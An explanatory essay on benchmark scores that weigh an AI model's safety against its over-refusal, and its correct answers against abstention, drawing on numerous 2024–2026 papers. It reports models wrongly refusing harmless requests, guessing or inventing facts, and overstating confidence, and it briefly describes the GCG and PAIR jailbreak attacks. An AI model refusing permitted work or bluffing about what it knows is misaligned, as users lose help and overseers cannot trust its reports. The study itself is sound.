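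TARS had the best line of operating points. Each line describes a training method, since changing the training mix can change more than a model's caution. The mix barely affected the imitation and preference methods, so their points cover only a short stretch, and any comparison outside it requires extrapolation. TARS came first against both GCG and PAIR, but the order of the weaker methods depended on the attack. Imitation was safer than reinforcement learning without reasoning against GCG, which uses the model's internals to find a string of text that gets past its defenses, but less safe against PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request.

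The sweep also helped Kim and colleagues judge individual design choices. A lighter first stage of training gave a better and wider curve. Scoring responses to harmful prompts with a general preference model, instead of mixing in harmless prompts with a separate reward, gave points that lay close to the original curve but covered less of it. If the two reward methods had each been tested at only one setting, they might have seemed to differ in quality when they mainly differed in range.

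A follow-up paper, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026), compares models at single points. Kim and Kumar trained a model to explore harmful ideas in its reasoning and then give a safe answer. They ranked models by the quadratic mean of the two rates, √[(*s*² + *h*²)/2]. Their model scored 0.930, compared with 0.910 for the closest variant of their own training and 0.909 for a larger TARS model. The quadratic mean is an odd choice because its exchange rate is *s*/*h*, so an extra point is worth more on the measure that is already higher. A model at (100, 84) scores slightly more than one at (92, 92), and a model that refuses everything gets 0.71. Readers therefore can't tell from the published ranking whether one model is better than another at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or just has a different level of caution.

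*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) ranks methods by the average of their attack success rate and over-refusal rate, where lower is better. On one version of Mistral 7B, its method has the best average but is not the safest. That result depends on an exchange rate of 1, which counts a point of attack success the same as a point of over-refusal. Reporting the exchange rate at which the method ties with each safer one would let readers who weigh the two differently check whether the ranking holds for them.

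Other papers claim something closer to dominance, which needs no sweep. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) trains one model to give feedback on another's responses, and reports that such feedback reduced both unsafe responses and over-refusals even before the two models were trained together. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) makes the weaker claim that its method reduces over-refusal without substantially weakening safety. With this method, a Llama 2 model answered 97 per cent of one set of harmless prompts, compared with 94 per cent for the strongest alternative. How small the loss of safety must be to show a real improvement depends on where the model starts. On a curve of constant *d′*, a model with a safety rate of 99 per cent could raise its answer rate from 94 to 97 per cent by giving up 1.3 points of safety.

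Training for both goals at once doesn't guarantee a real improvement. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) used preference training on four open models that carry out tasks with simulated tools. The models were trained for safety, for helpfulness, for one and then the other, or for the average of the two, and every task was scored on both measures. Across all of these configurations, safety and helpfulness fell close to a single downward-sloping line (*R*² = 0.77), and the models trained on the average were at another point on that line.

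Some of the recorded attempts in the training data scored well on both safety and helpfulness, and the two scores were almost unrelated across attempts (*R*² = 0.01). For example, a model could gather information with its tools and then offer the user clear choices before taking any action. Plaut notes that other methods of training for several goals might find such strategies. If he had tested only the models trained on the average, he could have reported a large gain in safety over the originals, but he would have had no trade-off line to show that the models had moved along it.

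## Scoring wrong answers against "I don't know"

In tests of factual knowledge, evaluators want a model to get many questions right and few wrong. A model can avoid errors by *abstention*, or declining to answer, for example by replying "I don't know". But it can't perfectly detect which of its answers would be wrong, so abstaining more often also loses some correct answers. A combined score can therefore rise because the model got better at detecting its likely errors, or only because it abstains more or less often.

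Models differ in which factual questions they can answer correctly, and so in which they should decline. Evaluators therefore can't sort the questions in advance into those to answer and those to decline, as they can sort harmful requests from harmless ones. Instead, they usually count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Let *c* now stand for the share of all questions that a model answers correctly (not for the criterion) and *r* for the share on which it abstains. The share it gets wrong is then 1 − *c* − *r*.

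### The confidence each score demands

SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions with a single agreed answer each, popularized this way of counting. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark with two measures, the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Its F-score is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to 2*c*/(2 − *r*). Later benchmarks such as *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) and *OpenHuEval* (2025), which covers Hungarian topics, use the same F-score. Wei and colleagues also describe a penalty score, in which a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*p*.

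All of these scores have straight level lines on a graph with *r* on the horizontal axis and *c* on the vertical axis. In the table, *k* is the value of the score.

| Score | Formula | Level line | Answering pays if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *c* | *c* = *k* | 0 |
| Correct given attempted | *c*/(1 − *r*) | *c* = *k*(1 − *r*) | the current score |
| F-score | 2*c*/(2 − *r*) | *c* = *k*(1 − *r*/2) | half the current score |
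| Penalty *p* | *c* − *p*(1 − *c* − *r*) | *c* = [*k* + *p*(1 − *r*)]/(1 + *p*) | *p*/(1 + *p*) |

The last column follows from the slopes. Suppose a model abstains on one more question, which it had a chance *q* of getting right. On average, *c* falls by *q* times as much as *r* rises, so the model moves along a line with slope −*q*. Abstaining raises the score if the score's level line is steeper than that. The steepness of the level line is therefore the confidence above which answering scores better, on average, than abstaining.

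Accuracy has flat level lines because it scores a wrong answer the same as "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score. The share correct among attempted questions instead rewards declining too many questions. A model can raise it by declining every question on which its confidence is below its current average, and a model that answers one question correctly and declines the rest scores 100 per cent.

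The F-score avoids both extremes, but it rewards a lot of guessing. Wei and colleagues credit Adam Kalai with noticing that a model scoring below 50 per cent should always guess when it is at least 50 per cent sure. The actual threshold is even lower. GPT-4o, with an F-score of 38.4, would have gained from any guess with more than a 19 per cent chance of being right. The threshold rises with the score, so a weak model gains from guesses that would lower a strong model's score.

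The next table shows how some of the models Wei and colleagues tested in 2024 score under two penalties. The first four columns of figures are percentages or scores out of 100, and the last two are penalty scores in points per 100 questions.

| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | F-score | *p* = 1 | *p* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 9.2 | 48.1 | 44.8 | −5.4 | −390 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 60.8 | 38.4 | −22.6 | −509 |
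| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 35.0 | −7.2 | −296 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 75.0 | 19.3 | 9.2 | −13.6 | −168 |

OpenAI's o1-preview has more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than GPT-4o, so it scores higher at any penalty. GPT-4o scores higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the penalty is below about 0.38, and lower when it is above that. At a penalty of 9, Claude 3 Sonnet ranks first among the eight models in the study, although it answered fewer than 6 per cent of the questions correctly. It ranks first because it attempted so few, and a model that declined every question would have beaten it with a score of zero.

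### Stating the price of an error

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that scores like accuracy help explain why models keep inventing facts. It compares two imaginary models with the same knowledge, one that admits when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The one that guesses gets higher accuracy, so developers who optimize for accuracy will favor guessing. In one test, an open model asked for Kalai's birthday "if you know" gave a different wrong date on each of three attempts. Even a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a guess always has higher expected accuracy than "I don't know".

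Adding more tests for invented facts won't help much, they argue, as long as the main benchmarks still reward guessing. They want evaluators to change how those benchmarks score answers. Under their proposal, the instructions state a *confidence target*, *t*, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A correct answer still earns 1 point and an abstention 0. A model with a chance *q* of being right can then expect

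*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is positive only if *q* is greater than *t*.

With a target of 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point. A model that is 60 per cent likely to be right gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 40 per cent likely to be right loses 0.2. With a target of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 60 per cent likely to be right would now score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average by answering, so it should abstain, while one that is 80 per cent likely to be right would still gain 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2.

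This is the same penalty score as before, with *p* = *t*/(1 − *t*), but stating the target changes what the test measures. If the instructions just tell a model to answer when it is "confident", one model may take that to mean 50 per cent and another 90. Their scores will then differ even if they know the same facts and are equally good at judging what they know. A stated target removes this ambiguity. An evaluator can also repeat the test with several targets to trace part of the model's trade-off curve, as varying a system prompt does.

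A model can lose points under a stated target even when it tries to follow it. Wei and colleagues asked models how confident they were in their answers, and the models consistently overstated it. A model that believes it is 80 per cent likely to be right when the true figure is 60 per cent will answer under a target of 0.75 and lose an average of 0.6 points each time. It is reasonable to penalise this, but a low score may then reflect ignorance, poor judgment of one's own knowledge, or disregard for the target, and the score alone is not enough to determine which.

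### How AA-Omniscience ranks models

The best-known current benchmark with a penalty is AA-Omniscience, from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The index is

100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

so *p* is 1 and the implied confidence target is 0.5. Partly correct answers count as 0, like abstentions. The instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but they don't mention the size of the penalty.

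At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Models reached similar scores in different ways. In its launch article, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low *hallucination rate*, the share of wrong answers among all questions the model did not answer correctly, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then took first place with 13 points. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed this mostly to its accuracy, which was 14 points higher than xAI's Grok 4, the previous leader on that measure.

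A reader can work out the share of wrong answers from the published accuracy and either the index or the hallucination rate, and then apply other penalties. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort got 39 per cent right and about 49 per cent wrong. The much smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16 per cent right and about 22 per cent wrong. Haiku is ahead on the index, with about −6 against −10, but GPT-5 leads by 14 to 5 if the penalty is 0.5. The two tie at a penalty of about 0.8, so a fairly small change in the penalty reverses their order.

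Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version might use a penalty of 0.5. They point out that a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth out of 36, although every real model attempted at least 42 per cent of the questions. That ranking isn't clearly a fault in the index. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, a model with more wrong answers than correct ones is worse than no model on those questions. Halving the penalty lowers the implied confidence target from 50 to 33 per cent, and whether that is right depends on how much errors harm the user, not on where a model that declined every question would rank.

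Scores have risen a lot since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy. It ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, Claude Opus 5.5 second with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 third with 46. Fable has the highest accuracy, 68 per cent, and its score of 46 implies that it got about 22 per cent wrong. Carbon's score and its hallucination rate of 11 per cent together imply that it got about 59 per cent right and 5 per cent wrong. The table compares Fable and Carbon at other penalties.

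| Penalty | Implied confidence target | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 57 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 56 | 57 |
| 1 (the published index) | 50% | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 75% | 45 | 2 |

Fable overtakes Carbon once the penalty falls below about 0.5, the value Jackson and colleagues suggested. The published figures are rounded, so the models are effectively tied there. Someone who checks every answer anyway might prefer Fable, but Carbon is clearly the better choice for anyone who relies on unchecked answers. But these calculations assume that each model's answers stay the same. If the instructions stated a target of 0.75, Fable might abstain more and score well above 2.

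The hallucination rate shouldn't be used alone to rank models, because a model can lower it by declining to answer nearly every question. In August 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1 per cent. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5, also led the index, with a score of 43.

Artificial Analysis combines the same results differently in its general ranking, the Intelligence Index. Raschka (2026) lists the weights in version 5.0, where accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10 per cent of the total and the non-hallucination rate (100 per cent minus the hallucination rate) for 5 per cent. A model that declined every question would get 5 of these 15 points. The formula can also lower the score of a model that rarely abstains when it answers one more question correctly and makes no new mistakes. A model like Fable, with 68 right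 answers out of 100, 22 wrong and 10 with no full answer, gets 6.8 points for accuracy and 5 × (1 − 22/32) = 1.56 for avoiding hallucination, or 8.36 in total. If it then answered one of the remaining 10 correctly, it would get 6.9 points for accuracy, but its hallucination rate would rise from 22/32 to 22/31 and its total would fall to 8.35.

### The Refusal Index

All of the scores so far mix how much a model knows with how well it recognizes what it doesn't know. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of the second ability alone. Its *Refusal Index* is the rank correlation, across questions, between the chance that a model refuses a question and the chance that it would answer wrongly. The index is 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse a question it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if its refusals have nothing to do with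 difficulty. Like *d′*, the index is meant to stay the same when only the model's caution changes.

An evaluator can't observe either chance from a single response, so Pan and colleagues run the test in two passes. The model may answer or refuse in the first pass. In the second, they repeat only the questions it refused and tell it that it must answer. Every question then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the model refused it at first and whether its answer, voluntary or forced, was correct.

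Suppose a model refuses 500 of 1,000 questions and gets 333 of the other 500 right. When forced to answer the 500 it refused, it gets 167 right. If it had refused at random, it would have got about 250 right in each half. The uneven split shows that the model is more likely to refuse questions it would get wrong.

To turn the four counts into a correlation, Pan and colleagues use a *Gaussian copula*, a model of how two quantities vary together that makes no assumption about how each is distributed by itself. It gives every question two hidden scores, one for the model's readiness to refuse and one for the question's difficulty, and treats them as a pair of standard normal variables with a correlation ρ. The model refuses if the first score is above a threshold fixed by its refusal rate, and it answers wrongly if the second is above a threshold fixed by its error rate. A computer then finds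 the ρ that makes the four counts most likely, and the formula

Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2)

converts it to a rank correlation. In the example, ρ is 0.5 and the index is 0.48.

For a given ρ and forced-answer accuracy, the copula predicts a trade-off curve. The curve starts at the forced-answer accuracy when the model refuses nothing and bends down to zero when it refuses everything. The next table shows the invented model at three points on one such curve, with the same knowledge and Refusal Index in every row.

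| Refused | Correct | Wrong | Correct given attempted | F-score | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45.6% | 34.4% | 57.1 | 50.7 | 11.3 | −57.4 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 66.7 | 44.4 | 16.7 | −16.7 |
| 80% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 78.2 | 26.1 | 11.3 | 2.6 |

As the model becomes more cautious, the F-score falls by half while the share of attempted questions answered correctly keeps rising. The middle row scores highest with a penalty of 1, and the last row scores highest with a penalty of 3. A developer could present any of these changes as progress.

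Pan and colleagues evaluated 16 models on five datasets: SimpleQA, a set of questions generated from Wikipedia, and three sets that give the model a misleading, contradictory or incomplete text. To test whether a model's caution affects the index, they ran SimpleQA with four first-pass prompts. The mildest prompt was to answer only if confident, and the strictest was to admit ignorance rather than risk an error. The prompts also included ten worked examples, zero to six of which showed a refusal.

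Across five models, the Refusal Index varied less than half as much between prompts as the F-score. Its *coefficient of variation*, which is the standard deviation across the four prompts divided by the mean, averaged 0.09, compared with 0.22 for the F-score and 0.19 for the share correct among attempted questions. The index also ranked models similarly to a method that takes more computation, in which the researchers sampled 100 responses to each question and used the share of refusals to predict errors. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.85.

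The Refusal Index and the F-score can rank real models in opposite orders. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 answered 34 per cent of questions correctly and refused 6 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 answered 9 per cent correctly and refused 85 per cent. GPT-4.1 has the higher F-score, 0.35 against 0.15, but the lower Refusal Index, 0.28 against 0.52, and the confidence intervals for the two index values don't overlap. Claude 3.5 Haiku also has an index of 0.52, with only 2 per cent correct, so a high index doesn't make a model useful. A reader also needs the model's accuracy when forced to answer, which fixes the height of the curve, and its refusal rate, which gives the model's position on the curve.

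### Weaknesses of the index

The average coefficient of variation of 0.09 for the index includes one clear failure, Google's Gemma-3-12B, at 0.23. The other four models were at 0.09 or less. Gemma answered only about 5 per cent of the questions correctly, which leaves few correct answers from which to estimate a correlation. Its published index of 0.25 lies outside its own 95 per cent confidence interval of −0.07 to 0.19, so something went wrong in the estimate or the interval. For Mistral's large model, the coefficient was 0.04 for the index and 0.06 for the F-score, so the index was hardly more stable than the F-score.

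The Refusal Index also ranks models less consistently than the F-score does. Pan and colleagues compared rankings across eight settings (the four SimpleQA prompts and four other tests), using a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and random rankings get 0.25. The F-score reached 0.90 and the index 0.47. They argue that the F-score ranks models consistently because it mostly follows accuracy. After they removed the part of each score that the correct-answer rate could predict, agreement fell to 0.10 for the F-score and stayed at 0.50 for the index. When they removed the effects of both correctness and refusal rates, the gap was smaller, with 0.39 for the F-score and 0.49 for the index.

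The reply is fair, since a score that mainly repeats accuracy adds little to it, but 0.47 is still not high. If the index measured a fixed trait of each model, the rankings should agree more closely across settings. Either a model's ability to recognize questions it can't answer varies a lot with the type of question, or the estimates are noisy. Pan and colleagues acknowledge the noise and estimate that the index needs about 25 per cent more questions than the F-score to be equally stable.

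The method also assumes that a forced answer is as good as the one the model would have volunteered, and it only works with models that comply when told to answer. Pan and colleagues count a second refusal as a wrong answer. A model that twice refused questions it could have answered would therefore appear to have refused them correctly, and its index would be too high.

The counts also can't confirm the copula. Once the refusal rate and the error rate are fixed, a table of four groups has only one free number left, and ρ is chosen to match it. Pan and colleagues report that the Gaussian copula fitted better on average than three alternatives, but each alternative could also match a single table with a positive correlation. The Student-*t* copula, one of the three, includes the Gaussian as a limiting case, so it shouldn't have fitted worse. The differences probably come from the fitting procedure.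 The four-prompt experiment is better evidence for the assumed curve, because it supplies several points per model instead of one.

### Questions that no model should answer

Abstention is easier to score when questions are unanswerable, because the evaluator knows in advance which ones a model should decline. The two rates from earlier sections apply again, with unanswerable questions in place of harmful requests. These questions seem to be hard for models. Across five models that Pan and colleagues tested, the Refusal Index averaged 0.48 on the Wikipedia questions, but 0.24 when the supplied texts contradicted each other and 0.32 when the text left out the answer.

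*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) built such a test from questions that come with a passage of text. It started with 100 questions that every leading model in the study answered correctly, so a later failure can't be due to the difficulty of the original question. Language models then introduced six kinds of defect, such as a passage that gives a company's revenue as both 10 and 12 million dollars. Each defect came in three strengths. A model should answer despite the mildest defects and refuse when they are stronger. Four models all had to approve each altered question, which left 1,600 test cases.

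The models are now old, but the results show how far apart two operating points can be. OpenAI's GPT-4o missed 4.3 per cent of the refusals it should have made and wrongly refused 62.8 per cent of the answerable questions. o4-mini missed 21.5 per cent of the refusals and wrongly refused 17.8 per cent of the answerable questions. A score that counted only missed refusals would put GPT-4o far ahead despite its many wrong refusals.

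The average of the two success rates is 66 for GPT-4o and 80 for o4-mini, and *d′* is 1.39 and 1.71 respectively. Both measures favor o4-mini, but neither proves that it is better at spotting defects. The break-even exchange rate is 2.6, so GPT-4o is better for someone who would accept more than 2.6 extra points of wrongly refused questions to avoid one point of missed refusals. The difference in *d′* disappears if the trade-off curve has a slope of about 0.74 on the *z* scales, which is within the range that Swets found most often in other fields. The two models could then lie on the same curve, with GPT-4o refusing much more readily.

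Some of GPT-4o's mistakes are also debatable. Questions with a mild defect count as answerable, and a careful person might hesitate over some of them. A human expert checked 180 of the altered questions and accepted 93 per cent.

The two kinds of error had a correlation of −0.78 across models. Muhamed and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off that forces models to be either too cautious or too permissive. But a correlation across different models doesn't show what any one model would lose by becoming more or less cautious.

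Muhamed and colleagues also checked whether models refused for the right reason, by asking for a code that named the defect. GPT-4o picked the right code only 54 per cent of the time, and models tended to choose missing information whatever the real problem was. The best model on this test, Claude 4 Sonnet, refused with the correct reason in 73 per cent of the cases that called for a refusal. On a second test with several documents per question, it did so in 36 per cent. Requiring the correct reason is a stricter standard than the safety rate, which gives full credit for a refusal made for the wrong reason. The reason matters when the user can fix the problem. A user who is told that information is missing will look for more text, when the real problem may be that two passages disagree.

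## Choosing and reporting a combined score

The right score depends on its purpose. A company releasing a model needs to know which version's mistakes will do the least harm at the level of caution users will encounter. A researcher who claims to have a better training method needs to show that the trade-off curve moved.

### The expected cost of mistakes

For a deployment decision, we can calculate what a model's mistakes will cost on average. Let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful, and *k* the number of wrongful refusals that would be as bad as one harmful answer. A request is harmful with probability *p*, and the model then complies with probability 1 − *s*, at a cost of *k*. It is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, and the model then refuses with probability 1 − *h*, at a cost of 1. The expected cost per request is therefore

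cost = *p* × *k* × (1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *h*)

A lower cost is better. The two error rates have fixed weights, so the exchange rate between them is *pk*/(1 − *p*) everywhere. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, so 100,000 requests include 100 harmful ones. The invented versions A (99, 64), B (95, 85) and C (91, 91) would then have these costs.

| Version | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Cost at *k* = 500 | Cost at *k* = 3,000 | Cost at *k* = 10,000 |
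|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 35,964 | 36,464 | 38,964 | 45,964 |
| B | 5 | 14,985 | 17,485 | 29,985 | 64,985 |
| C | 9 | 8,991 | 13,491 | 35,991 | 98,991 |

C is best at *k* = 500, B at 3,000 and A at 10,000. B overtakes C at about 1,500, and A overtakes B at about 5,250. The plain average corresponds to a *k* of 999, which makes C best.

If the company can adjust the model's caution, it isn't limited to these three settings. Cost is lowest where the curve's exchange rate equals *pk*/(1 − *p*). On the curve through A, B and C, the lowest-cost point is about (86, 94.5) for *k* = 500, which is less cautious than C, and about (98.6, 68.5) for *k* = 10,000, which is close to A.

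The calculation is reliable only to the extent that the test resembles real traffic. Over-refusal tests use harmless prompts that sound alarming, unlike most real requests. Suppose that 2 per cent of harmless requests resemble the test prompts and that every version answers all the others. Wrongful refusals then drop to 719 for A, 300 for B and 180 for C. At *k* = 500, A becomes the best version, with a weighted total of 1,219 compared with 4,680 for C, and it remains the best at any *k* above about 105. A company that put the same measured rates straight into the formula, without this adjustment, would have chosen the wrong version.

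Harmful requests also differ in how much damage an answer can do. A single *k* for everything from insults to weapon instructions averages over whatever mix the test contains. An evaluator with enough prompts can give each category its own *p*, *k* and safety rate, then add up the losses.

### When *k* is unknown or disputed

People who disagree about *k* may still agree on the choice. If one adviser puts *k* at 6,000 and another at 50,000, both should choose A. Publishing the values of *k* at which the ranking changes (break-even exchange rates in another form) is therefore more useful than arguing for one value.

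If the best version changes within the plausible range of *k*, the company can look for the one with the smallest worst-case extra cost. Suppose *k* could be anywhere from 500 to 10,000. At worst, choosing A costs 22,973 more than the best choice would have, choosing B costs 19,021 more, and choosing C costs 53,027 more. B has the smallest worst case, although it isn't the best choice at either end of the range.

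A company that can assign probabilities to *k* needs only the mean of *k*, because the cost rises linearly with *k*. A small chance of very serious harm can therefore strongly affect the choice. If *k* has a 90 per cent chance of being 500 and a 10 per cent chance of being 100,000, its mean is 10,450 and A has the lowest expected cost, even though C will probably turn out better.

Some disputes about *k* are actually disputes about *p*. If only 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, the best version changes at values of *k* about ten times as high, and C becomes the best version at *k* = 10,000. A developer can therefore justify different levels of caution for different users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes such an arrangement. Both models have the same weights. Fable is open to everyone and has stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity,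 while only vetted people and organizations have direct access to Mythos.

### Four ways to report the two measures

Expected cost can't support a claim of technical progress, because it also changes when a model is made more or less cautious. The fourth version from the first section, here called D, is at (99, 75). At *k* = 500, its expected cost is 25,475 per 100,000 requests, nearly twice C's. But if the developers chose the settings that minimize each model's expected cost, D's would be about 9,300 and C's about 12,500. C is therefore the better choice for a customer who can't change the settings, and D is better for a developer who can.

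The next table shows what four common designs make of these versions.

| Design | Result |
|---|---|
| Two rates and no score | D dominates A; no other pair is settled |
| Highest answer rate with a safety rate of at least 95 | B (85), then D (75) and A (64); C fails |
| Weighted average with the weights varied | C leads with less than 60% of the weight on safety, B from 60% to 71%, D above 71% |
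| Discriminability (*d′*) | D 3.00; A, B and C 2.68 |

Publishing two rates and no combined score lets readers decide how much each measure matters and see when a gain on one came with a loss on the other. But the rates alone don't rank two models unless one is at least as good as the other on both. Many readers will average the rates in their heads, which counts a point on either measure equally even though nobody decided that it should.

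A floor suits a regulator, or a company with a fixed safety requirement. It is easy to explain, and a model can't make up for failing on safety by being more helpful. The exchange rate is infinite below the floor and zero above it, so a small change in the floor can change which model wins. B wins with a floor of 95, but D wins with a floor of 96, even though it scores ten points lower on answering harmless requests.

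Sampling error also matters most near the floor. If the floor is 95 per cent, a model with a true safety rate of exactly 95 per cent will pass a test of 500 harmful prompts about half the time. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is above the floor, an evaluator should allow at most 16 failures, which means a measured rate of at least 96.8 per cent.

If developers can adjust each model's caution to meet the floor exactly, the same design is a good test of progress. At a safety rate of 95 per cent, A, B and C would all answer 85 per cent of harmless requests, and D would answer 91 per cent.

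Varying the weights shows which model ranks first under which value judgments. This helps less when the range of plausible weights is so wide that every model ranks first at some point in it. A model that some users would want may also never rank first on a weighted average. A model at (93, 87) would not rank first at any weights, because a random mixture of B and C scores slightly higher on both measures. Yet someone who needs a single model with a safety rate of at least 92 per cent should choose it over all four versions in the table.

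When the four designs are applied to the rates as measured, only the discriminability index shows that A, B and C are equally able. It is therefore useful evidence of progress if the assumed shape of the curve is roughly right and the rates aren't too close to 100 per cent. But it doesn't show whether a model is fit for release. A and C have the same *d′*, but at *k* = 10,000 C's mistakes do more than twice as much harm as A's.

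Every report should include the two rates, because a reader can calculate the other three from them, but not the reverse. A report should also include expected cost if it informs a deployment decision, and a curve or a discriminability index if it makes a claim about ability.

### Training and selecting on a score

Developers who train a model on a score, or use one to choose among candidates, tend to raise it in whatever way is easiest. Making a model more or less cautious usually takes less work than making it better at telling requests apart.

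Changing a system's caution can raise the score only up to a peak, and any further gains have to come from a better curve. In the equal-width normal model, the highest average a system can reach is the share of a normal distribution below *d′*/2, which is 91 per cent for a *d′* of 2.68 and 93.3 per cent for a *d′* of 3.00. The average therefore ranks systems by ability if developers have fully tuned all of them for it. But all the systems will then have the level of caution that maximizes the average, so a company that needs a model like A will find only models like C.

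Selection also inflates the winner's score. If 36 candidates are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of one point, the highest score will be about 2.1 points too high on average. Retesting the chosen model on prompts not used in the selection removes this bias.

A more serious problem arises when the score leaves out one of the two measures. In *SLIM*, Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo (2026) studied how to merge models, which means combining the parameters of several specialized versions of one base model in chosen proportions. They had eight versions each of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, specialized in following instructions, mathematics, coding, translation or safety. For each base model, they ran 36 tests, covering each version alone and every equal mixture of two, and fitted a quadratic surface to the results. They then chose the mixture at the highest point they found on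 the surface. The surface overestimated that mixture's score by 2.2 points for Gemma and 1.4 for Llama. Overestimates are to be expected, because a search for the highest point tends to end where the estimate is too high.

The score was the average of five results, one for each specialty. The safety result was the share of harmful prompts the model refused, and it made up a fifth of the score. Because the safety tests contained no harmless prompts, nothing in the score directly penalized over-refusal.

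On Llama, the chosen mixture had the highest average of 11 methods on tests not used to select it. It refused 75.6 per cent of harmful prompts. When Jeong and colleagues tested all the methods on 940 harmless prompts, it also refused 16.3 per cent of those, the highest rate of the 11. When they replaced the safety result with the average of the safety rate and the answer rate, the Llama mixture fell from first to second place, behind an evolutionary search that had used 200 tests instead of 36. With safety left out, it came third. The Gemma mixture, which refused only 5.6 per cent of harmless prompts, stayed fourth when the score included over-refusal.

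The revised average halves the weight on refusals of harmful prompts, from 0.2 to 0.1 per point, and also subtracts 0.1 for each point of over-refusal. If we keep the original weight and subtract 0.2 for each point of over-refusal instead, the evolutionary search still leads, by 45.1 to 44.0, so the halved weight isn't the reason the mixture lost first place.

Much of the mixture's high safety result probably comes from caution. The model from the evolutionary search refused 52.6 per cent of harmful prompts and 3.3 per cent of harmless ones, which gives it a *d′* of 1.90, compared with 1.68 for the mixture. The criteria are much further apart, at 0.89 for the evolutionary-search model and 0.14 for the mixture. A single curve with a slope of about 0.73 on the *z* scales would pass through both models.

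Jeong and colleagues also checked how the best mixture would change if safety counted for less. When all five results had equal weight, the safety-trained version made up 30 per cent of the mixture for Llama and 26 per cent for Gemma. When safety had half the weight of the other results, those shares fell to zero and 16 per cent. These are predictions from the fitted surface, not tests of new models, but they suggest that the choice of weights determined whether the Llama mixture included any specialized safety training.

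The revised ranking can't show which mixture the method would have chosen if the score had included over-refusal from the start, because every model in it came from a search that didn't reward answering harmless prompts.

### An empty corner

In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) kept the two measures separate. They wrote or adapted 1,235 harmful prompts about topics such as weapons, terrorism and fraud, and paired each with a harmless prompt on a similar subject. They tested 14 models in English and Korean, with some prompts set in the United States and others in South Korea. A panel of three language models scored risk by answering up to seven yes/no questions about the harmful content of each response, with each "yes" weighted one, two or three depending on severity.

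No model had both a risk score below 15 and an over-refusal rate below 2 per cent. Solar Open, a Korean model, had low risk but refused about 19 per cent of harmless prompts, more than any other model. Three other Korean models had low over-refusal rates but above-average risk.

Lee and colleagues take the empty corner as a sign that there is room for improvement. That is reasonable, but the empty corner doesn't prove that no model could reach it. They chose the corner's limits, and looser ones might have included a model. The points also come from 14 different models, not from one trade-off curve. The prompt writers had refined their attacks against American models, so the positions of Korean and American models aren't fully comparable.

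The risk score also contains an exchange rate. Each response's score is the weight of its "yes" answers as a percentage of the total weight for that prompt, so severity counts within a prompt but not between prompts. For example, a response that reveals one critical detail, with a weight of 3 out of a possible 12, scores 25, while a full answer to a prompt with only three questions, all from the mildest tier, scores 100.

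The over-refusal results also show why lower risk in Korean should not be read on its own as greater safety. For prompts without local details, risk was on average about 10 points lower in Korean than in English. But the models from closed developers were more cautious in Korean and, if anything, slightly worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. They refused 11.3 per cent of harmless prompts in Korean, compared with 7.0 per cent in English, and 65.9 per cent of harmful prompts, compared with 61.2 per cent. Calculated from these averages, the criterion was 0.40 in Korean and 0.60 in English, and *d′* was 1.62 in Korean and 1.76 in English.

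Caution doesn't fully explain the difference, because 12 of the 14 models also produced less harmful content in Korean when they didn't refuse. Part of the difference may come from the test, since many prompts used tricks that the writers had refined in English and that may have worked less well in translation. When Lee and colleagues removed the tricks and made the same requests plainly, the average difference between the languages almost disappeared. Closed models still complied 4.5 points less often in Korean, but the open models from outside Korea complied 6 points more often.

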